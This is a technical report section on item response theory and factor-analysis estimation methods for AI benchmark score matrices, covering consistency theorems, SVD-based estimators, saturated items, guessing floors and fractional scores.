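Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* describes two solutions. One is conditional likelihood, which eliminates the incidental parameters before estimation. In the example above, the odds e^δ on a split item do not contain b_j. A researcher can therefore maximise the likelihood of which model solved each split item, given that only one did. The resulting estimate, log(w/(1 − w)), tends to the correct value of 1. With more AI models, the researcher conditions on how many of them solved each item.

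For the Rasch model, Pfanzagl's *On the Consistency of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimators* gives a condition on the incidental parameters under which the conditional method is consistent, and proves that no method is consistent without it. The condition would fail, for example, if each new item were so much easier than the last that the two AI models almost never got different results, because later items would then add almost no information about δ.

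Conditional likelihood works only if conditioning on some total removes the unwanted parameters. In the Rasch model, that total is the number of right answers. In the 2PL, the total weights each right answer by the item's discrimination, which is unknown, and models with several factors have the same problem. The conditional likelihood also doesn't contain the parameters it eliminates, so the researcher has to estimate those in a second step.

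The other solution is marginal likelihood, which averages over the incidental parameters. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that maximum likelihood recovers the structural parameters if the incidental ones are independent draws from one common distribution, even if that distribution and its general shape are unknown. With two AI models and an unlimited number of items, this means treating the difficulties as random draws, as the usual version does with the abilities. Both versions require an assumption about where the rows or columns came from, and integrals that take a lot of computation.

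Neither remedy recovers both the AI models' abilities and the items' loadings when only the number of models or only the number of items grows. If the number of items, J, is fixed, marginal likelihood can estimate the loadings accurately, but each ability is still estimated from only J answers. A Rasch item that an AI model has an even chance of solving provides information of 1/4 about the model's ability, so the standard error after J such items is 2/√J, or 0.2 for 100 items, however many other AI models take the test. In their work on joint maximum likelihood, Chen and colleagues point out that with J fixed, no estimation method can reduce the average error of the response probabilities to zero.

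### Haberman's theorem for the Rasch model

Letting N and J grow together removes the inconsistency of the joint method. Haberman (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Exponential Response Models*, established this for the Rasch model, and Haberman (2006), in *Joint and Conditional Estimation for Implicit Models for Tests*, extended it to items with more than two possible scores. Abilities and item parameters must stay within fixed bounds. Then, as N and J grow,

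- the largest error among all the item parameters tends to zero;
- the error in any given ability tends to zero, and so does the share of abilities that are off by more than any fixed amount;
- the largest error among all the abilities tends to zero if log(N)/J also tends to zero.

The last condition is there because the unrestricted joint estimate is infinite for a perfect score. The chance that one test-taker solves everything falls exponentially with the number of items, but more test-takers mean more chances of a perfect score. Suppose 2,720 people each have a 90 percent chance on every item. With 71 items, about 1.5 of them should get a perfect score by luck. With 142 items, the expected number is below 0.001. If J is fixed and N keeps growing, someone eventually gets everything right or everything wrong, and Haberman proves that the probability that finite joint estimates exist goes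 to zero.

Those numbers match Haberman's example, a field trial of the TOEFL English test with 2,720 people and 71 items. One person did get the maximum score. Among the others, the standard error of ability was 0.25 in the middle of the scale and 1.01 for someone one point below the maximum.

Error bars for the item parameters are harder to justify than the estimates themselves. The bias that doubled the gap above shrinks in proportion to 1/J, while the sampling error of an item parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bias therefore becomes negligible relative to the sampling error only if √N/J, or equivalently N/J², tends to zero. In the TOEFL data N/J² is 0.54, which Haberman considers uncomfortably large. With 500,000 test-takers and the same 71 items, it would be 99. Adding test-takers without adding items makes the confidence intervals worse, because they narrow around a slightly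 biased value.

Haberman prefers conditional estimation for this reason and sees joint estimates mainly as starting values for it. The practical difference may be modest, since Robitzsch's *A Comparison of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* simulated tests of different lengths and found variants of both joint and conditional likelihood competitive with marginal likelihood. But Haberman's theorem covers binary items that measure a single factor with equal discrimination, while recovering capability factors requires several factors with unknown loadings.

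### Several factors in the linear case

Economists first solved the version of this problem with several factors for linear factor models. In these models, PCA gives inconsistent estimates when the number of items is fixed, because the unknown abilities are multiplied by unknown loadings. A linear regression with a separate intercept for each person avoids this difficulty because the noise in the estimated intercepts averages out, so the slopes remain consistent (Newey, 2007).

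Suppose there are endlessly many AI models and one factor with variance 1, on which every item has a loading of 1. Half the items have noise variance 1 and the other half have noise variance 3. PCA looks for the direction of greatest total variance and does not separate the factor from the noise, so it gives the noisier items larger loadings. With J items, the ratio between the two estimated loadings, which should be 1, is

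(1 + √(1 + m²))/m, where m = J/2.

Suppose every item has a true loading of 1 on a single factor with variance 1, and the items have independent noise, with variance 1 for half of them and 3 for the other half. Principal component analysis then gives the noisier items loadings that are too large relative to the others, by a factor of 2.41 with two items, 1.22 with ten and 1.02 with a hundred. The bias shrinks because the variance that the factor produces along its own direction grows in proportion to the number of items, J, while the noise never contributes more than 3 in any direction. Linear factor analysis avoids this bias by estimating a noise variance for each item, but it still has only J scores from which to estimate each AI model's ability.

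James Stock and Mark Watson proved in 2002 that principal components recover the factors of a linear factor model, up to a rotation, when N and J both grow. Their rows were months and their columns were economic statistics. In 2003 Jushan Bai added convergence rates and normal approximations, which in this report's notation require √N/J to tend to zero for the loadings and √J/N to tend to zero for the abilities. The condition for loadings matches Haberman's, although his statistical model is quite different. These theorems allow weakly correlated noise, which strict local independence does not. They also require each factor to affect enough columns that its share of the total variance does not shrink toward zero as J grows.

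These results do not apply directly to a matrix of zeros and ones. The two-step SVD method is one way to extend them. Another is to keep the item response model and work with its likelihood.

### Joint maximum likelihood with bounded parameters

Chen and colleagues took the second route for complete matrices. Their cap on the parameters has two parts:

√(1 + ‖θ_i‖²) ≤ C and √(d_j² + ‖a_j‖²) ≤ C,

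where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The sum d_j + a_j·θ_i then always lies between −C² and C². Their default for the logistic curve is C = 5√K, so with one factor the sum can reach 25, where the chance of a wrong answer is about one in 70 billion. In practice this is a loose restriction.

Their theorem on probabilities assumes that

1. the true parameters obey the same cap;
2. the link function f is differentiable, and both |f′|/(f(1 − f)) and f(1 − f)/(f′)² stay finite between −C² and C².

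The second of these ratios would become infinite if the curve had a flat stretch. On a flat stretch, different values of the sum give the same probability, so no one could tell from the answers which value was correct. The logistic and normal curves both meet the theorem's conditions. A curve with a guessing floor also meets them if the researcher fixes the floor in advance, say at 0.25 for four-option questions. The theorem for the SVD method is stricter, because it excludes any floor above zero.

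Write M_ij for the true sum d_j + a_j·θ_i and M̂_ij for its estimate. With K known, Chen and colleagues prove that

(1/NJ) Σ_i Σ_j (M̂_ij − M_ij)² ≤ C₂ √((N + J)/(NJ))

with probability at least 1 − C₁/(N + J). The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the cap but not on N or J, and the bound holds for matrices of any size. Since (N + J)/(NJ) = 1/N + 1/J, neither dimension can bring the right-hand side to zero alone:

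| AI models (N) | Items (J) | √(1/N + 1/J) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.014 |

With 100 AI models, increasing the number of items from ten thousand to a million improves the bound by half a percent. The table shows rates rather than actual errors because C₂ can be enormous. At the default cap with one factor, the ratio f(1 − f)/(f′)² for the logistic curve reaches about 7 × 10¹⁰, and a constant of roughly that size makes the bound useless for estimating the error in a particular matrix.

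The average squared error of the response probabilities therefore tends to zero, as does the share of cells whose probability is off by more than any fixed amount. To extend this result to the loadings, Chen and colleagues add two conditions. They standardise the abilities to be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and they require the smallest of the K singular values of the true loading matrix to be at least a positive constant times √J. A factor confined to ten items violates the second condition, because the sum of its squared loadings stops growing as more items are added. If item loadings are independent draws from a distribution that varies in all K directions, the second condition holds with near certainty in a long test.

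Under these conditions, the average error in the estimated loadings, after the best rotation, converges to zero in probability as the numbers of models and items grow. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate for the loadings or any error bars.

#### How the estimator performs in simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated tests with 100 to 500 items, 10 or 25 times as many test-takers as items, and 3 or 10 factors. Each item depended on a random subset of the factors. They generated 100 matrices for each of the 20 combinations, the largest with 12,500 rows. The errors in the estimated probabilities and loadings both fell steadily as the numbers of test-takers and items grew together.

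They also tested whether cross-validation finds the right number of factors, K. This method hides part of the matrix, fits statistical models with different values of K to the rest, and selects the K that best predicts the hidden answers. With three true factors and a choice between 2, 3 and 4, it was right every time. With ten true factors and a choice between 9, 10 and 11, it was right every time with 200 items or more, but with 100 items it was right in only 68 percent of runs with 1,000 test-takers and 86 percent with 2,500. These tests compared only three neighbouring values of K, while a researcher with real data has to choose from a wider range.

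The comparison with marginal likelihood used only two factors to keep the grid method's computation manageable. Marginal likelihood recovered the loadings better in small matrices, but the joint method did better once the numbers of items and test-takers were both large enough. The joint method estimated the response probabilities better at every matrix size. Results were similar whether abilities followed the normal distribution that the marginal method assumed or a skewed one. With 500 items and 5,000 test-takers, the joint method took a median of 80 seconds and the marginal method more than 2,000.

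The marginal method's error in the loadings first fell and then rose as the matrix grew, even when its assumed distribution was correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the fixed grid of 31 points per factor. This is plausible, because 500 answers determine an ability so precisely that most of the probability can fall between two grid points. For ten factors, they used a marginal algorithm that replaces the grid with random sampling. Its error in the loadings also rose with the size of the matrix, perhaps because its default stopping rule ended the search too early. The simulations are therefore good evidence against the two programs at their usual settings, but weaker evidence against marginal likelihood itself.

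Chen and colleagues also fitted a smaller matrix of real data, the answers of 824 women to a 79-item personality questionnaire designed to measure three traits. They selected three factors by cross-validation, and after rotation the women's estimated positions on these factors correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 with their total scores on the three intended scales. So the method can find a designed structure with far fewer than 500 items, at least when the designers wrote separate items for each trait.

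### Marginal likelihood when both numbers grow

Marginal likelihood is the more popular method, but until September 2026 nobody had proved that it is consistent for nonlinear models when N and J both grow. Cui and Xu (2026) proved this in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Asymptotic Theory for Latent Variable Models*. They study the usual estimator, which assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and they allow for that assumption to be wrong.

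Assuming the wrong distribution of ability does little harm in a long test because the answers outweigh the assumption. For example, if an AI model has a 50 percent chance of answering each item correctly and every item has a loading of 1, each answer carries 1/4 unit of information about the model's ability, while the assumed normal distribution carries 1 unit in total. The assumption then pulls the ability estimate about 29 percent of the way towards zero with 10 items, but only 0.4 percent with 1,000 items.

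The main conditions are these:

- K is fixed and known, and answers are independent given the abilities.
- The true abilities are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, uncorrelated factors of variance 1, and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's (up to a constant). Its shape is otherwise free.
- Item parameters are bounded, and every factor continues to matter as the test grows.
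- The log-likelihood of each answer is concave in the sum d_j + a_j·θ_i, with limits on how fast it flattens. The logistic curve satisfies this.
- J grows neither more slowly than some positive power of N nor faster than some larger power.

Cui and Xu then prove that both the average error and the largest error in the item parameters tend to zero, up to a rotation. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of N, the typical error is of order 1/√N + 1/√J. The squared error is therefore of order 1/N + 1/J, while the bound of Chen and colleagues shrinks only like the square root of 1/N + 1/J. The two theorems concern different quantities, but the comparison suggests that the older bound is looser than necessary.

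The proof was difficult because the marginal likelihood is almost flat in some directions, even at the true parameters. For example, doubling every loading and halving every ability changes no response probability. Only the abilities' assumed variance of 1 makes the likelihood lower after such a change, and this effect shrinks relative to that of the answers as J grows. Cui and Xu handle this by defining an artificial estimator that uses the true parameters to avoid the flat directions, then showing that the real estimator is close to it. The flatness also causes problems when computing standard errors. The conventional method inverts one huge matrix of second derivatives for all the items together, and Cui and Xu's estimate of this matrix was unusable in every simulated data set they examined. Their own formula inverts a small (K + 1) × (K + 1) matrix for each item.

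#### Growth conditions for loadings and for abilities

Valid error bars need more than consistency, and the requirement differs between the two sides of the matrix.

The estimated loadings of a single item are approximately normal if the number of items, J, grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of AI models, N (that is, if J is at least N^(1/2 + c) for some c > 0). This is because, as Haberman found for the Rasch model, the error from not knowing the abilities, which is of order 1/J, must be smaller than the sampling error in the loadings, which is of order 1/√N. The estimated loadings are then as precise in large samples as if the abilities were known.

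For the abilities of a single AI model, the roles of N and J are reversed. Sampling error is of order 1/√J and the leftover error is of order 1/N, so Cui and Xu's condition essentially requires N to grow slightly faster than √J. A square matrix satisfies both conditions. If J grew like N³, the estimates would still be consistent and the error bars for loadings would be valid, but the error bars for abilities would be too narrow, because they would imply more precision than the items' estimated loadings allow.

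In simulations with three factors, 300 to 1,000 rows and 150 to 600 binary items, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true item parameters 93.0 to 94.7 percent of the time and the true abilities 92.6 to 94.4 percent. Coverage was usually lowest with the fewest items. It barely changed when the abilities followed a uniform distribution or a mixture of two normal distributions instead of a single normal distribution.

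These tests departed only mildly from the assumed normal distribution, however, because both alternatives are symmetric and the two parts of the mixture lie so close together that their sum has a single peak. Cui and Xu's application to real bird surveys departs further. They fitted five factors to the number of stops at which observers detected each of 595 species on 2,124 survey routes in the United States. The estimated positions of the routes fell into about twelve clusters, far from a single normal distribution, yet the factors followed recognisable geography, such as the divide between eastern and western species near the 100th meridian. Since nobody knows the true factors, this shows that the results are sensible but cannot show whether they are accurate.

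Clustered abilities are therefore not a problem in themselves. The marginal theorem requires the abilities to be independent draws, which is doubtful when one AI model is a modified copy of another. But the joint theorem of Chen and colleagues makes no assumption about where the abilities came from, so AI models can have similar abilities for any reason, as long as their answers are independent given those abilities.

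## Singular value decomposition of binary and bounded scores

The likelihood methods in the previous section move towards a maximum in small steps and can stop at a local one. An SVD has a unique solution, which a computer finds quickly even for a matrix with millions of cells. However, an SVD applied directly to zeros and ones finds factors that do not exist.

### How PCA turns difficulty into a factor

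Suppose four AI models answer four items in perfect order of difficulty, so that whoever solves an item also solves all the easier ones.

| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single ability explains every cell. Put A to D at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one scale and the items at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and each AI model solves exactly the items below it. But the singular values are 2.88, 1.00, 0.65 and 0.53. None of them is zero, so the SVD needs four layers to reproduce the matrix. This is the second layer:

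| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ⅓ | 0 | −⅓ | −⅓ |
| B | ⅓ | 0 | −⅓ | −⅓ |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |

This layer contrasts the easiest item with the two hardest, and psychometricians call it a difficulty factor. If item 1 were simple arithmetic and items 3 and 4 were proofs, an analyst might well misread it as "calculation versus reasoning".

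The SVD needs more than one layer to reproduce these scores because every column of a layer is a multiple of the same pattern. The column for item 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the column for item 4 is (0, 0, 0, 1), and neither is a multiple of the other.

Subtracting the column means, as PCA does, does not help. Davis-Stober, Doignon and Suck (2015), in *A Note on the Eigensystem of the Covariance Matrix*, worked out the components for any number n of perfectly ordered items, assuming that every total score from 0 to n is equally common. There are n components, and the variance of the k-th is

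1 / [4(n + 1) sin²(kπ / (2(n + 1)))].

With four items, the components account for 65, 18, 10 and 7 percent of the total variance. As the number of items grows, the first three shares approach 61, 15 and 7 percent, so more data doesn't remove the false factors. Louis Guttman described the pattern of the components' loadings in 1950. All items load in the same direction on the first component. The second separates easy items from hard ones, and the third separates items of medium difficulty from the easiest and hardest.

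Real items are not perfectly ordered, so Davis-Stober and colleagues also simulated 5,000 test-takers with normally distributed ability. The components differed greatly from the formula when every item had a discrimination of 1. They came much closer with a discrimination of 3, and the largest component matched almost perfectly with 32 or more items. Highly discriminating items, which psychometricians consider good, therefore make the problem worse.

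Survey researchers face the same problem. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, simulated 2,400 data sets in which a single factor determined the answers to questions with five ordered options. The usual rules for choosing the number of factors very often gave more than one. The risk of finding extra factors rose with the number of items and with the spread of their average scores, and it fell slightly when the answers contained more random noise. A benchmark with thousands of items, some of which nearly all AI models solve and others hardly any, has both of the features that raised the risk. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* describes a simulation by Green in which PCA also extracted too many factors from binary scores generated by the three-parameter model, which includes guessing.

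A low share of variance for the first component is not evidence of several abilities either. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 AI models and 100 items with one ability. When they used the exact probability of each right answer and compared items by how they ranked the AI models, the first component explained 100 percent of the variance. When they drew a single right or wrong answer for each model and item, it explained 49 percent, even with a correlation measure designed for binary data.

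### Undoing the curve between two decompositions

The example below has one ability, three items with the same discrimination, and no noise. The log-odds of a probability P are log(P/(1 − P)), the inverse of the logistic curve.

| Ability of the AI model | Probability on the easy, medium and hard item | Log-odds | Log-odds minus the item's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.02 | 0, −2, −4 | −2, −2, −2 |
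| 0 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.50 | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

PCA of the probabilities gives two components. The smaller one explains 5 percent of the variance and contrasts the easy item with the hard one. There is only one component when PCA is applied to the log-odds, because the three centred log-odds columns are identical.

*Why Are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (2017) studies the general case, in which a matrix comes from applying a smooth curve to a few hidden variables. Such a matrix usually has full rank, but a low-rank matrix approximates it well.

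An analyst who has only zeros and ones can't take log-odds directly, since the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities first:

1. **Decompose the raw matrix.** They apply an SVD to the zeros and ones without centring them.
2. **Discard the noise.** They keep every layer whose singular value is at least 1.01√N, and at least K + 1 layers in any case. The sum of these layers is a first estimate of the probabilities.
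3. **Truncate.** Some of these estimates fall below 0 or above 1. The algorithm moves everything below a small number ε up to ε, and everything above 1 − ε down to 1 − ε. The default ε is 0.0001.
4. **Apply the inverse link.** With the logistic curve, each estimate becomes a log-odds between −9.2 and 9.2.
5. **Centre.** The mean of each column is the estimated intercept of that item. The algorithm subtracts it.
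6. **Decompose again.** A second SVD, cut off after K layers, gives the loadings and the abilities.

The threshold in step 2 is based on the largest possible noise. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P), which is at most 1/4. In a large matrix of independent noise with variance 1/4, the largest singular value is about (√N + √J)/2, which is at most √N when there are at least as many AI models as items. A layer above the threshold is therefore very unlikely to be pure noise. Keeping at least K + 1 layers, one for each factor and one for the intercepts, helps retain weak factors that fall below the threshold.

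### What the consistency theorem requires and gives

Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm is consistent under five conditions, in addition to local independence and a known K.

- **A1: bounded items.** The intercept and loadings of every item stay below a fixed limit. This keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the inverse link magnifies errors.
- **A2: abilities that vary in K ways.** The AI models' abilities are independent draws from one distribution, in which no factor is constant or a combination of the others. The distribution need not be normal. Zhang and colleagues add that fixed abilities would also do if they met corresponding conditions.
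- **A3: an invertible curve.** The link function rises smoothly and strictly from 0 to 1, with a limit on its steepness. Otherwise step 4 would not be possible or would not give the right answer.
- **A4: factors that matter to many items.** This is the same condition on the loading matrix as in the joint-likelihood theorem. Without it, and benchmarks may fail it, noise could hide a factor in the second SVD.
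- **A5: at least as many AI models as items.** This mainly simplifies the proof, and similar results hold for the opposite shape.

The truncation level ε must also suit the data. A value that is too large cuts off true probabilities near 0 or 1, and one that is too small can let a few wild estimates dominate the second SVD. If abilities are bounded, any sufficiently small constant works. If they have normal-like tails, ε must shrink as the number of items J grows, but only very slowly. With three factors, Zhang and colleagues' formula would let it shrink by at most about a fifth between 100 and 10,000 items.

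Write A* for the true loading matrix and Â for the estimate. As N and J grow, the theorem gives

min over O of (1/JK) ‖A* − ÂO‖² → 0 in probability,

where O is any K × K matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In other words, the loadings are consistent on average, up to a change of axes. The theorem gives no error bars, and the authors name this as a limitation of the method.

A further theorem helps identify the true number of factors, K. When the algorithm is run with more than K factors and the singular values from the second SVD are divided by √(NJ), the K-th value stays above some positive constant as the matrix grows, while the next one tends to zero. A plot of the values in descending order (a scree plot) must therefore show a drop after the K-th once the matrix is large enough. In an example with five true factors, 200 items and 4,000 test-takers, Zhang and colleagues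 asked for ten factors and found an obvious gap after the fifth. Plain PCA offers no such guarantee, since in the perfectly ordered items above the second component keeps 15 percent of the variance however large the matrix becomes. The new theorem does not cover that example, because perfect order requires infinite discrimination, which A1 forbids. For a real matrix, nobody knows the constant in advance, so a weak additional factor could look the same as noise.

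### A slow guarantee and much better simulations

The price of the method's speed is a weak guarantee of accuracy. For bounded abilities, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is of order J^(−1/(K+2)). In their work on structured tests, Chen and colleagues prove an error of order J^(−1) for joint maximum likelihood, which is the best that any method can guarantee under those conditions. To halve the order for joint likelihood takes twice as many items, whatever the number of factors. For the SVD method it takes far more:

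| Factors (K) | Order of the SVD bound | Increase in items that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 3 | J^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 5 | J^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| 10 | J^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

With three factors, a benchmark of 1,000 items would have to grow to 32,000, and the number of AI models would have to keep pace.

These are upper bounds, and the true error may shrink much faster. The proof uses little about the link function beyond a limit on its steepness, but the logistic curve is also infinitely smooth (analytic). Results for networks suggest how much this smoothness matters. In these networks, each member has a hidden position in d dimensions, and a function called a graphon turns two positions into the probability of a link. *Rates of Convergence of Spectral Methods for Graphon Estimation* (2017) studies a similar SVD with a threshold. For a dense network of n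 members and an analytic graphon, it proves that the error is at most of order log^d(n)/n. With d = 3, going from 10,000 to a million members shrinks this rate by a factor of about 30, compared with 2.5 for n^(−1/5). *Minimax Optimal Probability Matrix Estimation For Graphon With Spectral Decay* (2024) adds that when the layers shrink quickly, the thresholded SVD is optimal up to a logarithmic term. Neither result applies directly to a response matrix, because a network has the same members as rows and columns. But they make it likely that the slow rate comes from the proof rather than the method.

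The errors in simulations also look much smaller than the bound. Zhang and colleagues generated tests with 4 or 8 factors, 200 to 1,200 items and 20 times as many test-takers as items. With 4 independent factors, 200 items and 4,000 test-takers, the average squared error of the loadings was about 0.006. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.08, while the nonzero loadings lay between 1 and 2. Errors fell as the matrix grew and were larger when the factors were correlated. Joint likelihood was more accurate in every setting but slower. It took about 17 minutes with 1,200 items and 8 correlated factors, compared with one minute for the SVD method.

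The simulated items, however, had intercepts between −1 and 1, so a test-taker of average ability had a 27 to 73 percent chance of answering each one correctly. No item was nearly impossible, and the simulation did not include lucky guesses. The results show that the algorithm works when its conditions hold, but they provide little evidence of how it performs on benchmark data that violate them.

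Zhang and colleagues recommend using the SVD to narrow down the number of factors, then running joint likelihood estimation from the SVD solution. This is sensible for AI data too, because joint likelihood estimation is more accurate and the SVD gives it a unique starting point. A variant of the SVD algorithm works on matrices with missing cells.

### Items that nearly every AI model passes or fails

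Condition A1 is the first that becomes hard to satisfy. If all of 4,000 AI models solve an item, its success rate must be very close to 1. Even if each AI model had a 99.9 percent chance, the probability that all of them succeed would be only 2 percent. The log-odds of 99.9 percent are 6.9, so the item's intercept is probably higher than that. The joint-likelihood method of Chen and colleagues has a default cap of 5 for one factor, so the cap determines the estimate instead of the data. A larger cap would accommodate the item but weaken their error bound.

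Items that nearly every AI model answers correctly provide very little information about the models' abilities. In the two-parameter logistic model, the information from one answer is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25a² at P = 0.5 and 0.0099a² at P = 0.99, so it takes about 25 items at P = 0.99 to provide as much information as one equally discriminating item at P = 0.5.

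These saturated items can make the SVD method's results worse. If the first decomposition overestimates a probability by 0.005, the log-odds change by 0.02 when the true value is 0.5, but by 0.70, or 35 times as much, when it is 0.99. The second decomposition gives both errors the same weight, so a large block of saturated items may produce a spurious factor. Zhang and colleagues warn that an extreme item is likely to distort the analysis.

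Standard software also has trouble. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports that mirt, a widely used program for marginal likelihood estimation, failed to converge on four of six benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard when fitting a single factor to each, with 2,211 AI models. The paper attributes the failures to badly conditioned data. Near-constant columns are a typical cause of bad conditioning.

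Takayama and Shimizu compared MMLU results from the first Open LLM Leaderboard with those from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), Stanford's collection of test results. Of 14,042 items, 660 (about 5 percent) had the same score for every AI model in at least one of the two sources. The share is probably lower in a large collection, since HELM contributed only about 79 AI models.

A much larger group of items failed to separate the AI models for other reasons. When Takayama and Shimizu fitted a single ability within each subject and required discriminations not to be negative, 3,697 items (26 percent) had an estimated discrimination of exactly zero. The share was 3 percent in high school government and politics and 45 percent in high school mathematics. On these items, AI models with higher estimated ability did no better than the rest. The answer keys could be wrong, the items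 could measure a different ability, or the models could be guessing. These items do not violate A1, but they add columns to the matrix without adding information about the fitted ability.

The obvious remedy is to remove saturated items before the analysis, which loses little information as long as the set of AI models stays the same. However, an item that all current models fail may separate models in the next generation.

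### Guessing floors

A guessing floor, such as 0.25 on four-option questions, violates condition A3. If the analyst ignores the floor and applies the ordinary inverse link, a weak AI model's log-odds of a correct answer can't fall below −1.1, however hard the item.

If we add a floor of 0.25 to every probability in the example above with three AI models and three items, the ordinary inverse link distorts the loadings. On the true scale, the strongest AI model is 4 logits ahead of the weakest on each item. After the ordinary inverse link, it appears to be ahead by 3.8 on the easy item, 3.0 on the medium one and 1.5 on the hard one. The hard item therefore seems to discriminate less than half as well as the easy one, although all three have the same discrimination. A difficulty factor also reappears, but it explains less than 1 percent of the variance, so the distorted loadings are the bigger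 problem here.

The MMLU results are consistent with this effect. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, which has no guessing floor, the three subjects with the lowest average discrimination (high school mathematics, abstract algebra and college mathematics) also had the highest median difficulty. Another possible explanation is that most AI models in that collection were too weak at mathematics for any test to separate them. Either way, low discrimination on hard multiple-choice items is poor evidence that the items are bad.

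Joint likelihood can include a known floor in the link function, as well as an upper limit below 1, for example to account for wrong answer keys. This does not recover the information lost because of these limits. For an AI model 4 logits below an item's difficulty, a floor of 0.25 cuts the information in an answer to about a twentieth of what it would be without a floor. The SVD method could subtract a known floor and rescale before taking log-odds, but the consistency theorem does not cover this step.

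In practice the floor is often unknown. An AI model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, and one that favours a particular answer letter guesses right more or less often depending on which letter is correct. Researchers usually estimate a separate floor for each item, as in the three-parameter model. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues prove results for that case.

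### Scores between 0 and 1

Many benchmark scores are not binary. Translation metrics produce fractions, graders award marks, and evaluators average over repeated attempts. The theorems cover some of these formats much better than others.

| Score | Main assumption | Guarantee when N and J both grow |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, converted to log-odds | Linear factors plus noise | Yes, but J counts benchmarks |
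| Right answers in R attempts at an item | Attempts are independent | Yes |
| Marks from 0 to T | An item's loadings are the same at every mark | Yes, for one pass mark at a time |
| Continuous score, converted to log-odds | Normally distributed noise | Only with other estimation methods |
| Probability of the correct option | The curve gives the right average | None |

The log-odds of average scores suit a linear factor model, for which the theorems on principal components hold as the number of columns J grows without limit. But averaging reduces each benchmark to a single column, and published tables have only about 6 to 20 columns. The log-odds are also only approximately linear in ability. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, all with discrimination 1. The log-odds of the average rise by 1.1 when ability rises from 0 to 3, and by 2.6 when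 it rises from 3 to 6. The noise also varies with the score. On a benchmark of 500 items, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.09 for an AI model that scores 50 percent and 0.32 for one that scores 98 percent.

If an AI model tries each item R times, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The theory that Chen and colleagues developed for structured tests covers the exponential family, which includes the binomial with a fixed R. Its guarantee therefore carries over if the attempts are independent given the ability and item parameters. Independence fails if an AI model always gives the same answer, and counting five identical answers as five observations makes the standard errors too small by a factor of √5, or 2.2. Even when answers are truly random, repetition only gives a more precise estimate of how that AI model performs on that item. If the model happens to know a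 particular fact, it will know it on every attempt, so the deviation from the curve remains. Takayama and Shimizu make the related point that repeated queries do not create additional AI models.

**Marks.** When graders award 0 to T points, Zhang and colleagues choose a pass mark t and record whether each score reaches it. In their statistical model, the intercept depends on the pass mark but the loadings do not:

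P(score ≥ t) = f(d_jt + a_j·θ_i)

The binary theorem then applies to each pass mark separately. They also suggest averaging the centred log-odds over all pass marks before the second SVD, which may improve accuracy. An analyst could treat a continuous metric the same way by cutting it at a few thresholds. This discards information but keeps the guarantee if the equation holds.

**Continuous scores with normal noise.** Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models*, avoid cutting. Their method, LEGO-IRT, assumes that the log-odds of a score Y_ij follow a normal distribution:

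log(Y_ij/(1 − Y_ij)) ~ N(a_jθ_i − b_j, σ_j²)

Each item has its own noise level σ_j. An extended version splits ability into a general part plus an offset for each metric or benchmark, and can mix binary and continuous items. Liao and colleagues tested the framework on 70 AI models and five benchmarks, and reported stable ability estimates from 3 percent of the items.

The equation cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. Replacing 0 with 0.001 gives log-odds of −6.9, while replacing it with 0.000001 gives −13.8, so an arbitrary choice can decide which items look extreme. For scores strictly between 0 and 1, LEGO-IRT is a linear factor model after the log-odds conversion, so the linear theorems are relevant to it. However, those theorems concern principal components, while Liao and colleagues use a Bayesian method that assumes prior distributions for all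 parameters. Estimates that stay stable in a subsample are useful in practice, but they can still be biased.

**Probabilities of the correct option.** Some evaluation systems record how much probability an AI model assigned to the right answer. Takayama and Shimizu (November 2026) treat this number q as a fractional response. They assume only that its average follows the two-parameter curve μ, and maximise the sum of

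q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)

over all cells. For q = 0 or 1 this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a wrong or right answer, so binary and fractional scores can share one analysis, and exact zeros and ones cause no difficulty. The method also needs no assumption about the distribution of q around its average. LEGO-IRT puts the curve in a different place. If the log-odds are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the average score is 0.77, whereas the curve at 2 gives 0.88. The two methods can therefore draw different conclusions from the same scores.

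A fractional score never has higher variance than a binary score with the same mean, and often has much lower variance. In simulations with 100 items and an initial sample of 100 AI models with binary scores, adding 50 models with fractional scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more with binary scores. Adding a few models with binary scores to a sample with fractional scores made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise scores equal weight.

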